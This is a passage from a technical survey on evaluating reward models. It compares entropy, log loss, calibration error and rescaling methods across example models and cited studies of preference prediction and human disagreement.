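| 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.043 | 1.918 | 75% |

Accuracy stays the same because every pair keeps the same predicted winner. Best-of-N selection would also choose the same responses. Training a model for low entropy alone would make its reward differences grow without limit.

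### Sharpness subject to calibration

If two models are calibrated and evaluated on the same data, the one with lower entropy is better. Among the pairs where a calibrated model gives one response a 0.9 probability of winning, that response wins 90% of the time. The average log loss on these pairs is therefore −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, which is the entropy of the prediction. The same is true for every other probability, so the model's mean entropy equals its expected log loss. Models A and B are both calibrated, and A's entropy is 0.063 lower, so its log loss is also 0.063 lower.

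The same argument works for the Brier score, with the mean of p(1 − p) in place of entropy.

In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) proposed that forecasters should generally aim to maximize sharpness subject to calibration. They illustrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a varying mean. One forecaster knew each mean and predicted the correct distribution. Another ignored the mean and always predicted the overall distribution of outcomes. Two others knew the mean but distorted their forecasts.

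The 90% intervals of all four forecasters contained between 89.5% and 90.7% of outcomes, and their PIT histograms looked flat, so these calibration checks couldn't separate them. But the intervals differed in average width, which was 3.29 for the correct forecaster, 3.62 and 3.68 for the two with distorted forecasts, and 4.65 for the one that ignored the mean. Log loss gave the same order, ranging from 1.41 to 1.75.

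But the sharper of two forecasters isn't always better, even when both have flat PIT histograms. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) gives a counterexample in which the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A forecaster alternates between two wrong predictions, one that puts half of the probability on the lowest third of the range and one that puts half on the lowest two-thirds. The two errors cancel out, so the PIT histogram is flat. The forecaster's differential entropy, the continuous version of entropy, is −0.059, lower than the correct forecast's 0, but its log loss is 0.057, worse than the correct forecast's 0. The wrong forecasts are also sharper only when sharpness is measured by entropy, because their average variance is larger than the correct forecast's.

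Lower entropy is better provided the model is autocalibrated, meaning that whenever it issues a particular prediction, the outcomes follow the predicted distribution (Pohle, 2020, *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*). For preference probabilities, this is the ordinary definition of calibration. For full distributions over ratings or rewards, it is much stricter than correct coverage. Alexander Tsyplakov proved the sharpness principle under this condition in 2011, but questioned the principle's practical value because it requires perfect autocalibration.

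One of Pohle's examples shows how sharpness misleads when a forecaster isn't calibrated. The forecaster has a noisy estimate of the mean of a Gaussian outcome, but reports a standard deviation of 1, which would be right only if the mean were known exactly. If the noise has a variance of 0.5, the log loss is 1.67. Widening the distribution to allow for the noise, and moving its centre towards the overall mean, lowers the log loss to 1.56. This better forecast is less concentrated, with an entropy of 1.56 rather than 1.42.

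Even a small calibration error can give the model with lower entropy a higher log loss. Model D has an ECE of only 0.018, and its entropy is 0.007 lower than Model A's, but its log loss is 0.242 higher.

### The gap between log loss and entropy

Since the two quantities are equal for a calibrated model, the difference between them is a simple check for miscalibration.

| Model | Mean entropy | Log loss | Gap |
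|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0 |
| B | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0 |
| C | 0.191 | 0.727 | 0.536 |
| D | 0.493 | 0.741 | 0.249 |

For a single pair, let y be 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap is then

log loss − entropy = (p − y) · (r₁ − r₂)

Replacing y with the true probability gives the expected gap. Model C's gap is (0.99 − 0.9) × 4.60 = 0.41 on clear pairs and (0.9 − 0.6) × 2.20 = 0.66 on close ones, for an average of 0.54. A positive gap means the model is overconfident on the whole, and a negative one means it is underconfident. For example, halving Model A's rewards produces a gap of −0.087.

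This check avoids several of ECE's problems. It uses no bins, and swapping the responses doesn't change it. Chance errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a calibrated model has an expected gap of zero on a test set of any size. For Model A, the gap on 1,000 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.015.

A gap of zero does not prove that a model is calibrated, because overconfidence on some pairs can offset underconfidence on others. Temperature scaling that minimizes log loss always produces a gap of zero on the data used to fit it. This is because the gap is the rate at which log loss rises per percentage increase in the scaling constant, and that rate is zero at the minimum.

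For Model C, the best constant to multiply the rewards by is 0.38. Its entropy and log loss are then both 0.515, but it predicts 0.85 on clear pairs, where the true probability is 0.9, and 0.70 on close pairs, where it is 0.6, so its ECE is 0.07. A zero gap between entropy and log loss means only that rescaling all the rewards by one factor wouldn't improve the log loss.

The gap also differs from the improvement a full correction would bring. Replacing Model C's predictions with the true probabilities would improve its log loss by 0.228, less than half of its gap. For Model D, the improvement would be 0.242, almost the whole gap.

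In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) study a similar gap in text generation, between a language model's entropy over the text it writes and its log loss on text written by people. They tested base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, from four families with up to 72 billion parameters. The models had more entropy per token than log loss, and the difference grew as the generated text became longer. Instruction tuning lowered entropy but raised log loss, so someone who tracked only entropy could mistake the change for an improvement. It also left the largest models with too little entropy.

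*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) shows that the mismatch can become large in long texts even if the model's distribution is very close to the true one. Small errors build up because a language model generates each token from its own earlier output. A reward model that assigns one probability to a given pair doesn't have this problem.

### Matching human disagreement

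For a close pair, where 60% of people prefer one response, the correct prediction has an entropy of 0.673 nats. Any prediction with lower entropy overstates how much people agree about that pair. A prediction's entropy should therefore match the entropy of the human judgments.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, turned this idea into a metric, the human entropy calibration error:

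error = entropy of the prediction − entropy of the human votes

They tested it on part of ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether a text makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Its creators had selected items on which no more than three of five earlier annotators agreed. Baan and colleagues compared RoBERTa, a language model they trained for this task, with an oracle that outputs the actual vote shares.

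| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on majority labels | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE on majority labels | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average size of the entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average distance from the vote shares | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The oracle has the worst ECE because its top answer always matches the majority label, while its average confidence is only 0.75. Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, using the temperature that minimized ECE on the test data. This removed most of RoBERTa's ECE but brought its predictions only slightly closer to the votes. It also changed the average entropy error from −0.26 to 0.12, so the model went from too certain to too uncertain.

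To see what a good model could achieve, they also built predictions from random samples of 20 votes per item and compared these with all 100 votes. Two such samples had almost the same distribution of errors. Both versions of RoBERTa made much larger errors on many items, so the limited number of votes can't explain the difference between the models and the samples.

The entropy error ignores which answer has the higher probability. A model that gives the favourite 0.4 on every close pair has an entropy error of zero, although it picks the wrong response each time. Baan and colleagues therefore also checked whether the model ranks the answers as people do, and measured the total variation distance between its prediction and the vote shares. With two outcomes, this is the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the vote share for either answer. They call this distance a proper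 scoring rule, but it is proper only if the human distribution is known almost exactly. With one vote per item, it becomes the absolute error, which is not proper.

With few votes, people also appear to agree more than they do, because small samples are often lopsided by chance. With four votes per close pair, the average entropy of the vote shares is 0.52 nats instead of 0.67, so a correct model would seem too uncertain by 0.15 nats. With 100 votes and three possible answers, the bias is only about 0.01 nats.

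Later work on reward models and LLM judges has also tried to match the distribution of human opinions. Li and colleagues, who trained raters to predict vote shares, note that a judge that only names a winner gives one response a probability of 1, a prediction with zero entropy. If people disagree, this prediction scores worse on average than the true probability under a strictly proper scoring rule.

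In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models identify pairs on which people disagree. They found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements, which suggests that most came from differences in taste and interpretation rather than mistakes.

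Ordinary reward models predicted similar reward differences whether or not annotators agreed on a pair, even when the training data included every annotator's label. On MultiPref, an LLM judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of the pairs with a clear human preference.

Zhang and colleagues then used small reward differences to identify the divisive pairs. For a Bradley-Terry model, this is the same as using high entropy, since both depend only on how close the preference probability is to 0.5. The AUC here is the chance that a divisive pair has higher entropy than a pair on which people agree. It was between 0.44 and 0.49 for the Bradley-Terry models that Zhang and colleagues trained, which is slightly worse than guessing. This may be because two responses can also have similar rewards when everyone finds them equally good.

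Models that predicted distributions were better at detecting disagreement. A Gaussian model trained on all the annotators' labels had an AUC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and a model that predicted ratings from 1 to 5 had an AUC of 0.648 on HelpSteer2. They were about as accurate as the ordinary models. These AUCs are still far too low for reliable detection of disagreement, but they show that the spread of a reward distribution can contain information about it that the preference probability lacks.

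The rating model measured disagreement by multiplying the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5, rather than by using entropy. Entropy is less suitable for this purpose because, like log loss, it does not depend on the order of the ratings, so an even split between 1 and 5 has the same entropy as one between 3 and 4.

### Separating label noise from model ignorance

With an ensemble, an evaluator can estimate how much of a prediction's entropy comes from label noise and how much from model ignorance. If the K members predict p₁ to p_K and their average is p̄, then

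H(p̄) = (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ) + mutual information

The first term on the right, the average entropy of the members, represents label noise. The mutual information, which represents ignorance, is the average amount by which uncertainty about the label would fall if we learned which member was right. This split is the entropy counterpart of the variance split in *RewardUQ*.

The two ensembles discussed earlier both have an average prediction of 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.673. In one, every member predicts 0.6, so the mutual information is zero and all the entropy is noise. In the other, half the members predict 0.95 and half predict 0.25, so the members' average entropy is 0.380. The mutual information is the remaining 0.293, or 43% of the total.

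Developers can use this split to decide which pairs to annotate. More data can reduce the uncertainty that mutual information measures, so pairs with high mutual information are good candidates. On a pair with high entropy but little mutual information, more labels would mostly confirm that people disagree.

Like entropy, both terms depend only on the predictions, so neither measures a model's quality. The mutual information is zero whenever all the members agree, even if they are all wrong. Shared mistakes are a particular risk when the members are small output layers on top of one language model.

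Mutual information is never negative, so the average prediction has at least as much entropy as the members do on average. Judging by entropy can therefore make a useful ensemble look worse than its members. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 in the example with predictions of 0.95 and 0.25. The members have an average log loss of 1.088, while the average prediction has a log loss of 0.673. Averaging lowers log loss by 0.41 but raises entropy by 0.29.

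### Rating entropy and accuracy in ENCORE

*Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a strong link between low entropy and high accuracy in safety ratings. The paper studies reward models that rate each response on several safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and combine the ratings into one reward. The language model Llama3-70B-Instruct rated responses from 0 to 1 on ten rules, using about 70,000 response pairs from the HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF datasets. For each rule, the researchers calculated the entropy of the ratings and the rule's accuracy, which is how often it gave the higher rating to the response that people preferred.

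Rules with higher entropy were less accurate. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on HH-RLHF, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF and −0.93 on the combined data. It was −0.89 in another test with a smaller rating model and 20 rules.

ENCORE weights each rule in proportion to e^(−H/2), where H is the rule's entropy, so a rule with 1 nat more entropy than another gets about 40% less weight. On the safety tasks in RewardBench, ENCORE was 88.5% accurate, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights set by a trained neural network. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

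ENCORE pools a rule's ratings of all the responses and calculates the entropy of the pooled distribution. Each rating is a single number with no spread of its own, so the entropy depends only on how the ratings vary across responses and doesn't measure uncertainty about any individual response.

Low pooled entropy can therefore be a sign of a useless rule. A rule that rates every response 0.8 can't rank any pair, but it has zero entropy, so ENCORE would give it the largest weight. This wouldn't change the ranking of responses, since the rule adds the same amount to every reward, but it shows that the lowest-entropy rule isn't necessarily the most accurate. The paper's appendix calls constant ratings unlikely and suggests that they might reflect a confident judgment that every response satisfies the rule.

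A rule with high pooled entropy can also be perfectly accurate. Suppose it spreads the preferred responses evenly over the ratings 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the rejected ones evenly over 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The pooled ratings are then uniform over ten values, which gives the highest entropy possible for ten values, but the rule always identifies the preferred response. A theorem in the paper states that rules with maximum entropy receive almost no weight in Bradley-Terry training. It assumes that such rules don't rate correct responses higher than incorrect ones, which excludes this example.

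The correlation therefore only shows how particular language models applied these safety rules, and it doesn't justify ranking reward models by entropy. Different models may use the rating scale differently, and a model's entropy can change without its judgments improving. For example, rounding every rating to 0 or 1 can't raise the entropy and usually lowers it, but it leaves the model unable to rank two responses that round to the same value.

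## Comparing reward models whose scales differ

Reward models have no shared unit. For the same response, one model may output 0.8, another 8 and a third 80. Many metrics change with the size of these numbers, even when the models differ only in scale.

### Units of a continuous reward

Suppose a model predicts a distribution for a continuous reward, and a change of unit multiplies every reward by a. The same probability now covers a range a times as wide, so the density is divided by a everywhere. Differential entropy and log loss therefore both rise by ln a, while the CRPS is multiplied by a.

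A Gaussian with standard deviation s has a differential entropy of 1.42 + ln s.

| Standard deviation | Differential entropy | Expected CRPS of a correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.88 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 0.564 |
| 10 | 3.72 | 5.642 |

The three rows could describe one model in three different units. The negative entropy means only that the standard deviation is below 0.242 in the chosen unit.

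If two models predict the same observations in the same unit, changing that unit doesn't affect the difference between their log losses or the ratio of their CRPS values, but it does change the ratio of their log losses. For example, a log loss of 1.52 is 7% higher than one of 1.42, but in a unit ten times as large the same two models score −0.78 and −0.88, and a percentage no longer makes sense. Evaluators should therefore report differences for log loss and ratios for the CRPS.

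A shared unit is not always enough, because a test set can mix quantities with very different spreads. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, give an example with two Gaussian quantities whose standard deviations are 0.1 and 1. Suppose one model predicts the wide quantity correctly but doubles the standard deviation of the narrow one. Another model predicts the narrow quantity correctly but gives the wide one 1.5 times its correct standard deviation. The table shows how much each mistake adds to the expected loss.

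| Mistake | CRPS | Log loss | Scaled CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow quantity, spread 2 times too wide | 0.009 | 0.318 | 0.137 |
| Wide quantity, spread 1.5 times too wide | 0.028 | 0.128 | 0.053 |

The CRPS favours the first model, although its relative error is larger, because errors on the wide quantity count ten times as much. Log loss favours the second. Bolin and Wallin propose the scaled CRPS for cases where relative errors matter. Written as a loss, it is

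E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|

where y is the observed value and X and X′ are independent draws from the prediction. The first term divides the typical error by the spread that the model predicted. On its own, that term would reward models for predicting enormous spreads, and the logarithm removes this incentive, which keeps the score proper. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) notes that a similar transformation works for other proper scores that always have the same sign.

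Bolin and Wallin also explain why a score shouldn't ignore scale altogether. If a correct narrow prediction and a correct wide one always scored the same, the score would give no credit for sharpness. The ordinary CRPS is sometimes the better choice. For example, if the reward is the number of minutes a response saves its reader, a ten-minute error matters more than a one-minute error, whatever the spread.

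### Rating scales with different numbers of levels

The entropy of a distribution over K ratings can't exceed ln K, which is 1.61 for five levels and 2.20 for nine. A model that gives every level the same probability has a log loss of ln K. A log loss of 1.5 is therefore only 7% lower than that model's on a five-level scale, but 32% lower on a nine-level scale.

The number of levels can depend on details unrelated to judging responses. The rating scale in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* stops at 9 because language models usually represent a single digit as one token but split larger numbers into several. A variant with ratings from 0 to 9 and unevenly sized quality tiers had almost the same average accuracy (73.8% versus 73.9%), although its maximum entropy was 0.105 nats higher.

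A common correction divides entropy by ln K, so that it always runs from 0 to 1. We can test this correction by expressing the same opinion on both scales. The bell curve in the table is centred on the middle of the scale and has a standard deviation of 15% of the scale's length.

| Opinion | Entropy, 5 levels | Entropy, 9 levels | Divided by ln K, 5 levels | Divided by ln K, 9 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
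| Every level equally likely | 1.61 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bell curve | 1.20 | 1.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Half lowest level, half highest | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

Dividing entropy by its maximum corrects for scale length perfectly when the distribution is even and fairly well when it is a bell curve. When opinion is split, the two models have equal entropy before the division, and the nine-level model appears more certain afterwards only because it leaves seven levels empty instead of three. Normalised entropy is therefore least reliable for the responses that people disagree about most sharply.

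Another option is to merge levels until the scales match. The developers of the ordinal model merged its nine ratings into three tiers (bad, normal and good) before calculating ten-bin ECE on RewardBench. They compared the tiers with labels that GPT-4o and humans had verified.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B without reward training | 69.6% | 26.7% | 96.3% |
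| Ordinal model | 81.0% | 10.6% | 91.7% |
| Ordinal model with tier training | 90.9% | 5.2% | 96.1% |

The accuracy here is probably the share of responses that the model put in the right tier, because the two ordinal models picked the better response in 91.3% and 88.9% of cases in the paper's main results. If so, each model's average confidence was at most its accuracy plus its ECE, and exactly that sum if the model was overconfident in every bin. If both models were overconfident in every bin, the model with tier training was about as confident as the untrained one, and its ECE was lower because it was right more often.

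Merging hides every error within a tier. Suppose annotators would rate a response 7 50% of the time, 8 30% of the time and 9 20% of the time, while a model gives all its probability to 9. After merging, both distributions put all their probability on "good", so the tier prediction is perfect. But the model's mean rating is 9 instead of 7.7, which could change the outcome of best-of-N selection. The tier training makes such errors more likely because it is designed to push ratings towards the ends of their tiers. The training also used the same three tiers as the test, so the ECE of 5.2% shows how well the model learned those tiers but provides little information about its individual ratings.

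Merging also removes the entropy within tiers, which on average makes up the difference between the entropy over the nine ratings and the entropy over the tiers. An even spread over 7, 8 and 9 has an entropy of 1.10 before they are merged into one tier and 0 afterwards. If the models have different rating scales, the tiers must also mean the same thing in each model. Five levels don't divide evenly into three tiers, so "normal" might cover one level in one model and three in another.

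### Clipping differential entropy to match discrete entropy

Some methods need to compare the entropy of a continuous prediction with that of a discrete one. Satici and Roberts (2025), in *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting*, trained agents that request a reward from their environment only when their confidence is low. The confidence combines the entropy of the agent's action probabilities with the entropy of a Gaussian reward model. Because the Gaussian's differential entropy has no fixed range, they clipped it to between 0 and 10, rescaled it to between 0 and 1, and subtracted it from 1 to get a confidence. They report that the entropy was within the 0 to 10 range before clipping in the vast majority of states.

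The resulting confidence depends on the unit of reward, so it can differ between environments even when the reward model is equally uncertain in both. In the paper's robot-arm environment, the reward is 0 if a block is in the right place and −1 otherwise. In its grid-world game, picking up a key earns 500 and an ordinary move earns −10. Suppose the reward model assigns equal probability to the two rewards in each environment. The standard deviation is then 0.5 for the robot arm and 255 for the game. With base-2 logarithms, which the paper's notation suggests, the confidence is 0.90 for the robot arm and 0 for the game. With natural logarithms, it is 0.93 for the robot arm and 0.30 for the game.

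The lower limit also hides differences. Every standard deviation below 0.242 gives an entropy below zero, so predictions with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.002 both get a confidence of 1.

The method still reduced the number of rewards the agents needed. In the game, the median fell from 226,000 to 116,000 with almost the same final score. In the robot-arm environment, it succeeded less than 20% of the time, and it worked only after Satici and Roberts added a term that lowers confidence when the agent has gone many steps without a reward. The small rewards could have caused this failure by making confidence too high, but the version without the reward model's entropy also failed there, so the unit can't be the whole explanation.

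A safer correction is to subtract the differential entropy of the environment's overall reward distribution, approximated by a Gaussian, from the entropy of the model's prediction. Multiplying rewards by a adds ln a to both entropies, so their difference doesn't change. In the example, if the two rewards were equally common overall, the difference would be zero in both environments because the model's prediction would match the overall distribution.

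### What preferences leave undetermined

Observations of a continuous reward fix its unit, but preferences don't. Fang and colleagues proved this for Gaussian reward models, where multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number changes no preference probability.

One might hope to solve this by fixing the amount of noise in people's choices. Suppose the preference probability is

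p = Φ( gap / √(1 + v) )

where the 1 is the variance of the choice noise and v is the extra variance from uncertainty about the two rewards. A gap of 1 with no extra variance gives Φ(1), or 84%. A gap of 2 with an extra variance of 3 gives Φ(2/√4), which is also 84%. The same trade is possible for the whole model at once. Starting from a model with no reward uncertainty, we can double every mean and give every response a variance of 1.5, so that each pair has an extra variance of 3. Every preference probability stays the same. One version is certain of every reward and the other is uncertain about all of them, but no amount of preference data can distinguish them.

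Comparisons between prompts are even less secure. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a version of Bradley-Terry in which each prompt has its own noise level:

p = σ( (r₁ − r₂) / q )

Here q is the noise level for the prompt. Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so multiplying that prompt's rewards and its q by the same number has no observable effect. This number can differ between prompts, for example 2 for a legal question and 10 for a poem. Therefore, even within a single model, preference data alone can't show that rewards are more uncertain for one prompt than for another.

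Ordinary Bradley-Terry models avoid the problem by setting the noise level to 1, a convention rather than a finding about people. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) notes that rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing this noise level, which it calls the temperature.

A reward model can learn standard deviations from preferences, but they are hard to interpret. When Fang and colleagues trained a Gaussian model on preferences alone, its predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated. Adding labels for two quality thresholds weakened the correlation, which suggests that the original standard deviations partly repeated information already in the means.

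### Preference probabilities as a common scale

The most general solution is to score every model on its preference probabilities, which have the same meaning in every model.

Each model needs its own formula for converting reward gaps into preference probabilities. A reward gap of 1 means a 73% preference under Bradley-Terry but 84% under a normal curve with unit noise, so applying the sigmoid to both models' rewards would make the second look underconfident. For reward distributions without a standard formula, such as the free-form ones in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025), an evaluator can draw many rewards for each response and count how often the first response's reward is higher.

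Fang and colleagues compared their models in this way. When they trained on MultiPref and tested on RewardBench, the Brier score was 0.209 for Bradley-Terry, 0.201 for the Gaussian model and 0.167 for the best version with threshold labels. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the same three models scored 0.236, 0.242 and 0.239. The common scale makes the scores comparable within each benchmark, and the threshold version's large advantage on RewardBench disappeared on PPE-P.

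The conversion discards the absolute level of the rewards, so developers who want to reject all responses below a quality threshold need a separate test with labels for individual responses.

Comparing raw reward gaps can mislead even when the models use the same formula. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, trained reward models on softened labels, which state a preference as a probability below 1. With uniformly softened labels, a Bradley-Terry model's average reward gap was 17% smaller than with ordinary labels, while its accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Its rewards also changed less when someone edited a response's length, sentiment or formatting. Shrinking every reward by 17% would also make these changes smaller, so they may not mean the model is more robust.

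To separate the two effects, Lin and colleagues multiplied the ordinary model's rewards by a constant so that the two models' average gaps matched on one set of prompts. They then compared how much edits changed each model's rewards on other prompts. The rewards from a model trained with uniformly softened labels and an objective called APLOT still changed less under both kinds of edits they tested. Any claim that a model's rewards are more stable needs a check like this.

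### Recalibrating before the comparison

Two models can use the same probability scale and still differ in how extreme their predictions are. If this is a correctable fault, an evaluator may want to fix it before comparing them. Temperature scaling divides every reward gap by one fitted number, T:

p = σ( (r₁ − r₂) / T )

A T above 1 makes predictions less extreme.

Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing curve by pooling adjacent predictions whose observed frequencies are in the wrong order, as Park and colleagues explain. Suppose predictions of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 are equally common, and the events happen 55%, 75% and 65% of the time. The last two frequencies are out of order, so the method replaces both predictions with their average frequency, 70%. Isotonic regression fits many more shapes than temperature scaling, but it needs more data and can turn different predictions into ties.

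*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of calibration method can matter. Its model scores a robot's progress on a task from camera images. The scores have no meaningful absolute scale, so the paper converts the difference between two images' scores into the probability that the first image shows more progress. The ECE of these probabilities was 0.043 with one fitted temperature and 0.001 with isotonic regression.

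Krack and colleagues fitted both corrections on one part of their evaluation data and tested them on another, so the almost perfect second figure shows only that a suitable curve exists for familiar tasks. On a drawer-closing task that was not in the training data, the model ordered only 51% of pairs correctly, compared with 93% on familiar tasks. Its average confidence would have to be close to 51% for the probabilities to be calibrated there, but Krack and colleagues report no ECE for that task.

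The table shows the log loss of each of the four example models with the best possible corrections. Each pair counts in both orders, as is usual with real data.

| Model | Log loss, uncorrected | Best temperature | Best monotone curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| B | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| C | 0.727 | 0.515 | 0.499 |
| D | 0.741 | 0.648 | 0.532 |

Model C overtakes Model B with either correction. Model D benefits less from temperature scaling, because softening its few one-in-a-million predictions also lowers its correct predictions of 0.9 to 0.68. A monotone curve does better but can't fix the one-in-a-million predictions, for which the true probability is 0.9. It can't raise them above the predictions of 0.1, so it maps both groups to 0.13.

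One correction may not suit every kind of prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the same reward can correspond to a different level of quality for a coding question than for creative writing. In *BALAR* (2026), which tests a method that lets language models gather information by asking questions, every fitted temperature on the iCraft-MD task was above 1, so the models had been overconfident. On the AR-DC task, every temperature was below 1. Applying either task's temperature to the other would have made the predictions worse.

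During reinforcement learning, the distribution of rewards changes as the language model's responses change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* warns that a correction fitted to an earlier version of the language model then stops being valid.

### When recalibration makes a comparison unfair

If developers will use a model's probabilities as they are, the uncorrected scores are the relevant ones. For example, a system that lowers the reward for uncertain predictions would work badly with Model C, which is almost never uncertain. Model B would be the better choice, but developers who compared the models after recalibration would pick the wrong one. If developers will fit a correction themselves, the corrected scores are more relevant, as long as the evaluator fits the correction on no more data than the developers will have.

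A monotone curve also corrects only the probabilities for pairs, not the rewards for individual responses, so a language model in training would still receive the old rewards. A temperature can be applied to individual rewards, because dividing every reward by T divides every gap by T.

Whether a difference in scale matters depends on how the developer uses the rewards. Best-of-N selection picks the same response at any temperature. Krack and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the best strategy in ordinary reinforcement learning. But RLHF usually subtracts a penalty when the language model drifts too far from its starting point. Doubling the rewards then has the same effect as halving the penalty, so the raw scale affects the outcome.

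*Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), a paper on open models for making decisions, recalibrated every system before comparing them. It fitted a separate temperature for each type of question, using the same procedure for its own models and public ones. Recalibration raised the overall score by 10.0 points for Gemma 4 12B and 6.7 for Gemma 4 31B, while the public systems with substantial improvements gained about 3 to 4 points. A ranking without recalibration could therefore have looked quite different.

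The paper also set any temperature below 1 to 1, so that calibration could not make predictions more extreme. This cautious choice means the procedure corrects overconfidence but not underconfidence. Many of the paper's own trained Qwen models had fitted temperatures below 1, so the limit put them at a disadvantage. Reporting scores both with and without recalibration is most informative, because the difference shows how much worse the raw model performs.

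### Reference models, ranks and overlap

Another way to remove the scale is to divide a model's score by that of a reference model. This cancels any constant factor, such as the factor of two between the two versions of the Brier score. However, different scoring rules can still disagree about whether a model is better than the reference. For example, a reference model that always predicts 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693. Compared with this reference, Model C is 14% better on the Brier score but 5% worse on log loss, and Model D is 28% better on the Brier score but 7% worse on log loss.

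For continuous rewards, dividing a model's log loss by a reference's log loss can fail. A Gaussian reference with a standard deviation of 0.242 has an expected log loss of zero, which leaves the ratio undefined. A narrower one has a negative expected log loss, which reverses the ranking of models. Subtracting the reference's log loss avoids both problems.

Ranks don't depend on a reward model's scale, because they stay the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the rewards. But they omit the sizes of the gaps between rewards, so they can't measure calibration. Rank-based metrics also depend on which items the evaluator compares. On the drawer-closing task, Krack and colleagues' model had a pairwise accuracy of 51% but a Kendall's tau of 0.47. Kendall's tau is a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, and 0.47 would mean about 73% of pairs in the right order if there were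 no ties. The accuracy included pairs from different attempts at the task, while Kendall's tau compared only images from the same attempt. Ranking responses to different prompts by their predicted spread doesn't solve the problem either, because preferences don't determine how those spreads compare.

Sun and colleagues use the overlap between reward distributions as a measure of uncertainty that doesn't depend on the unit. They point out that a large standard deviation needn't mean much uncertainty. A response with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 is easy to rank if its competitors have means of −10,000 and 10,000. One with a standard deviation of 1 is hard to rank if its competitors have means of −1 and 1. Their measure, the Bhattacharyya coefficient, is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate. For two Gaussians, it is

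overlap = √( 2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²) ) · exp( −(m₁ − m₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)) )

Means of 2.0 and 0.8 with standard deviations of 1 have an overlap of 0.84. Multiplying all four numbers by 10 leaves it unchanged.

Overlap still does not measure how uncertain a preference is. Two responses with equal means but standard deviations of 1 and 3 have an overlap of only 0.77, although the model gives each an even chance of being preferred. The pair with an overlap of 0.84 has a preference probability of 0.80, so ranking by overlap would wrongly treat that pair's preference as the more uncertain of the two.

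Overlap also doesn't solve the problem of undetermined spreads when the choices themselves are noisy. A gap of 1 with no reward uncertainty and a gap of 2 with a variance of 1.5 per response both gave a preference of 84%, but the overlap is 0 in the first case and 0.72 in the second. Sun and colleagues' model includes such noise through its sigmoid, so its preference data do little to determine the overlap.

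They also average each response's overlap with many other responses, including responses to other prompts. Adding 5 to every reward for one prompt would not change its preference probabilities, but it could change all of these average overlaps. Comparing two models' average overlaps therefore requires the same set of responses and some evidence, such as quality labels, that rewards for different prompts share a scale.

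## Combining several metrics into one score

The table gives the main metrics for the four example models.

| Metric | Better direction | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Higher | 75% | 75% | 75% | 73.4% |
| Brier score | Lower | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.214 | 0.181 |
| Reliability (part of the Brier score) | Lower | 0 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.016 |
| Resolution (part of the Brier score) | Higher | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
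| Log loss | Lower | 0.499 | 0.562 | 0.727 | 0.741 |
| ECE | Lower | 0 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.018 |
| Mean entropy | None | 0.499 | 0.562 | 0.191 | 0.493 |
| Log loss minus entropy | Closer to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.536 | 0.249 |

Model A, which outputs the true probabilities, is best or tied for best on every metric where either higher or lower values are better. The order of the other three models changes from metric to metric. Evaluators who want a single ranking often combine several metrics into one score, and the ranking then depends on how they combine them.

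### Direction, units, weights and overlap

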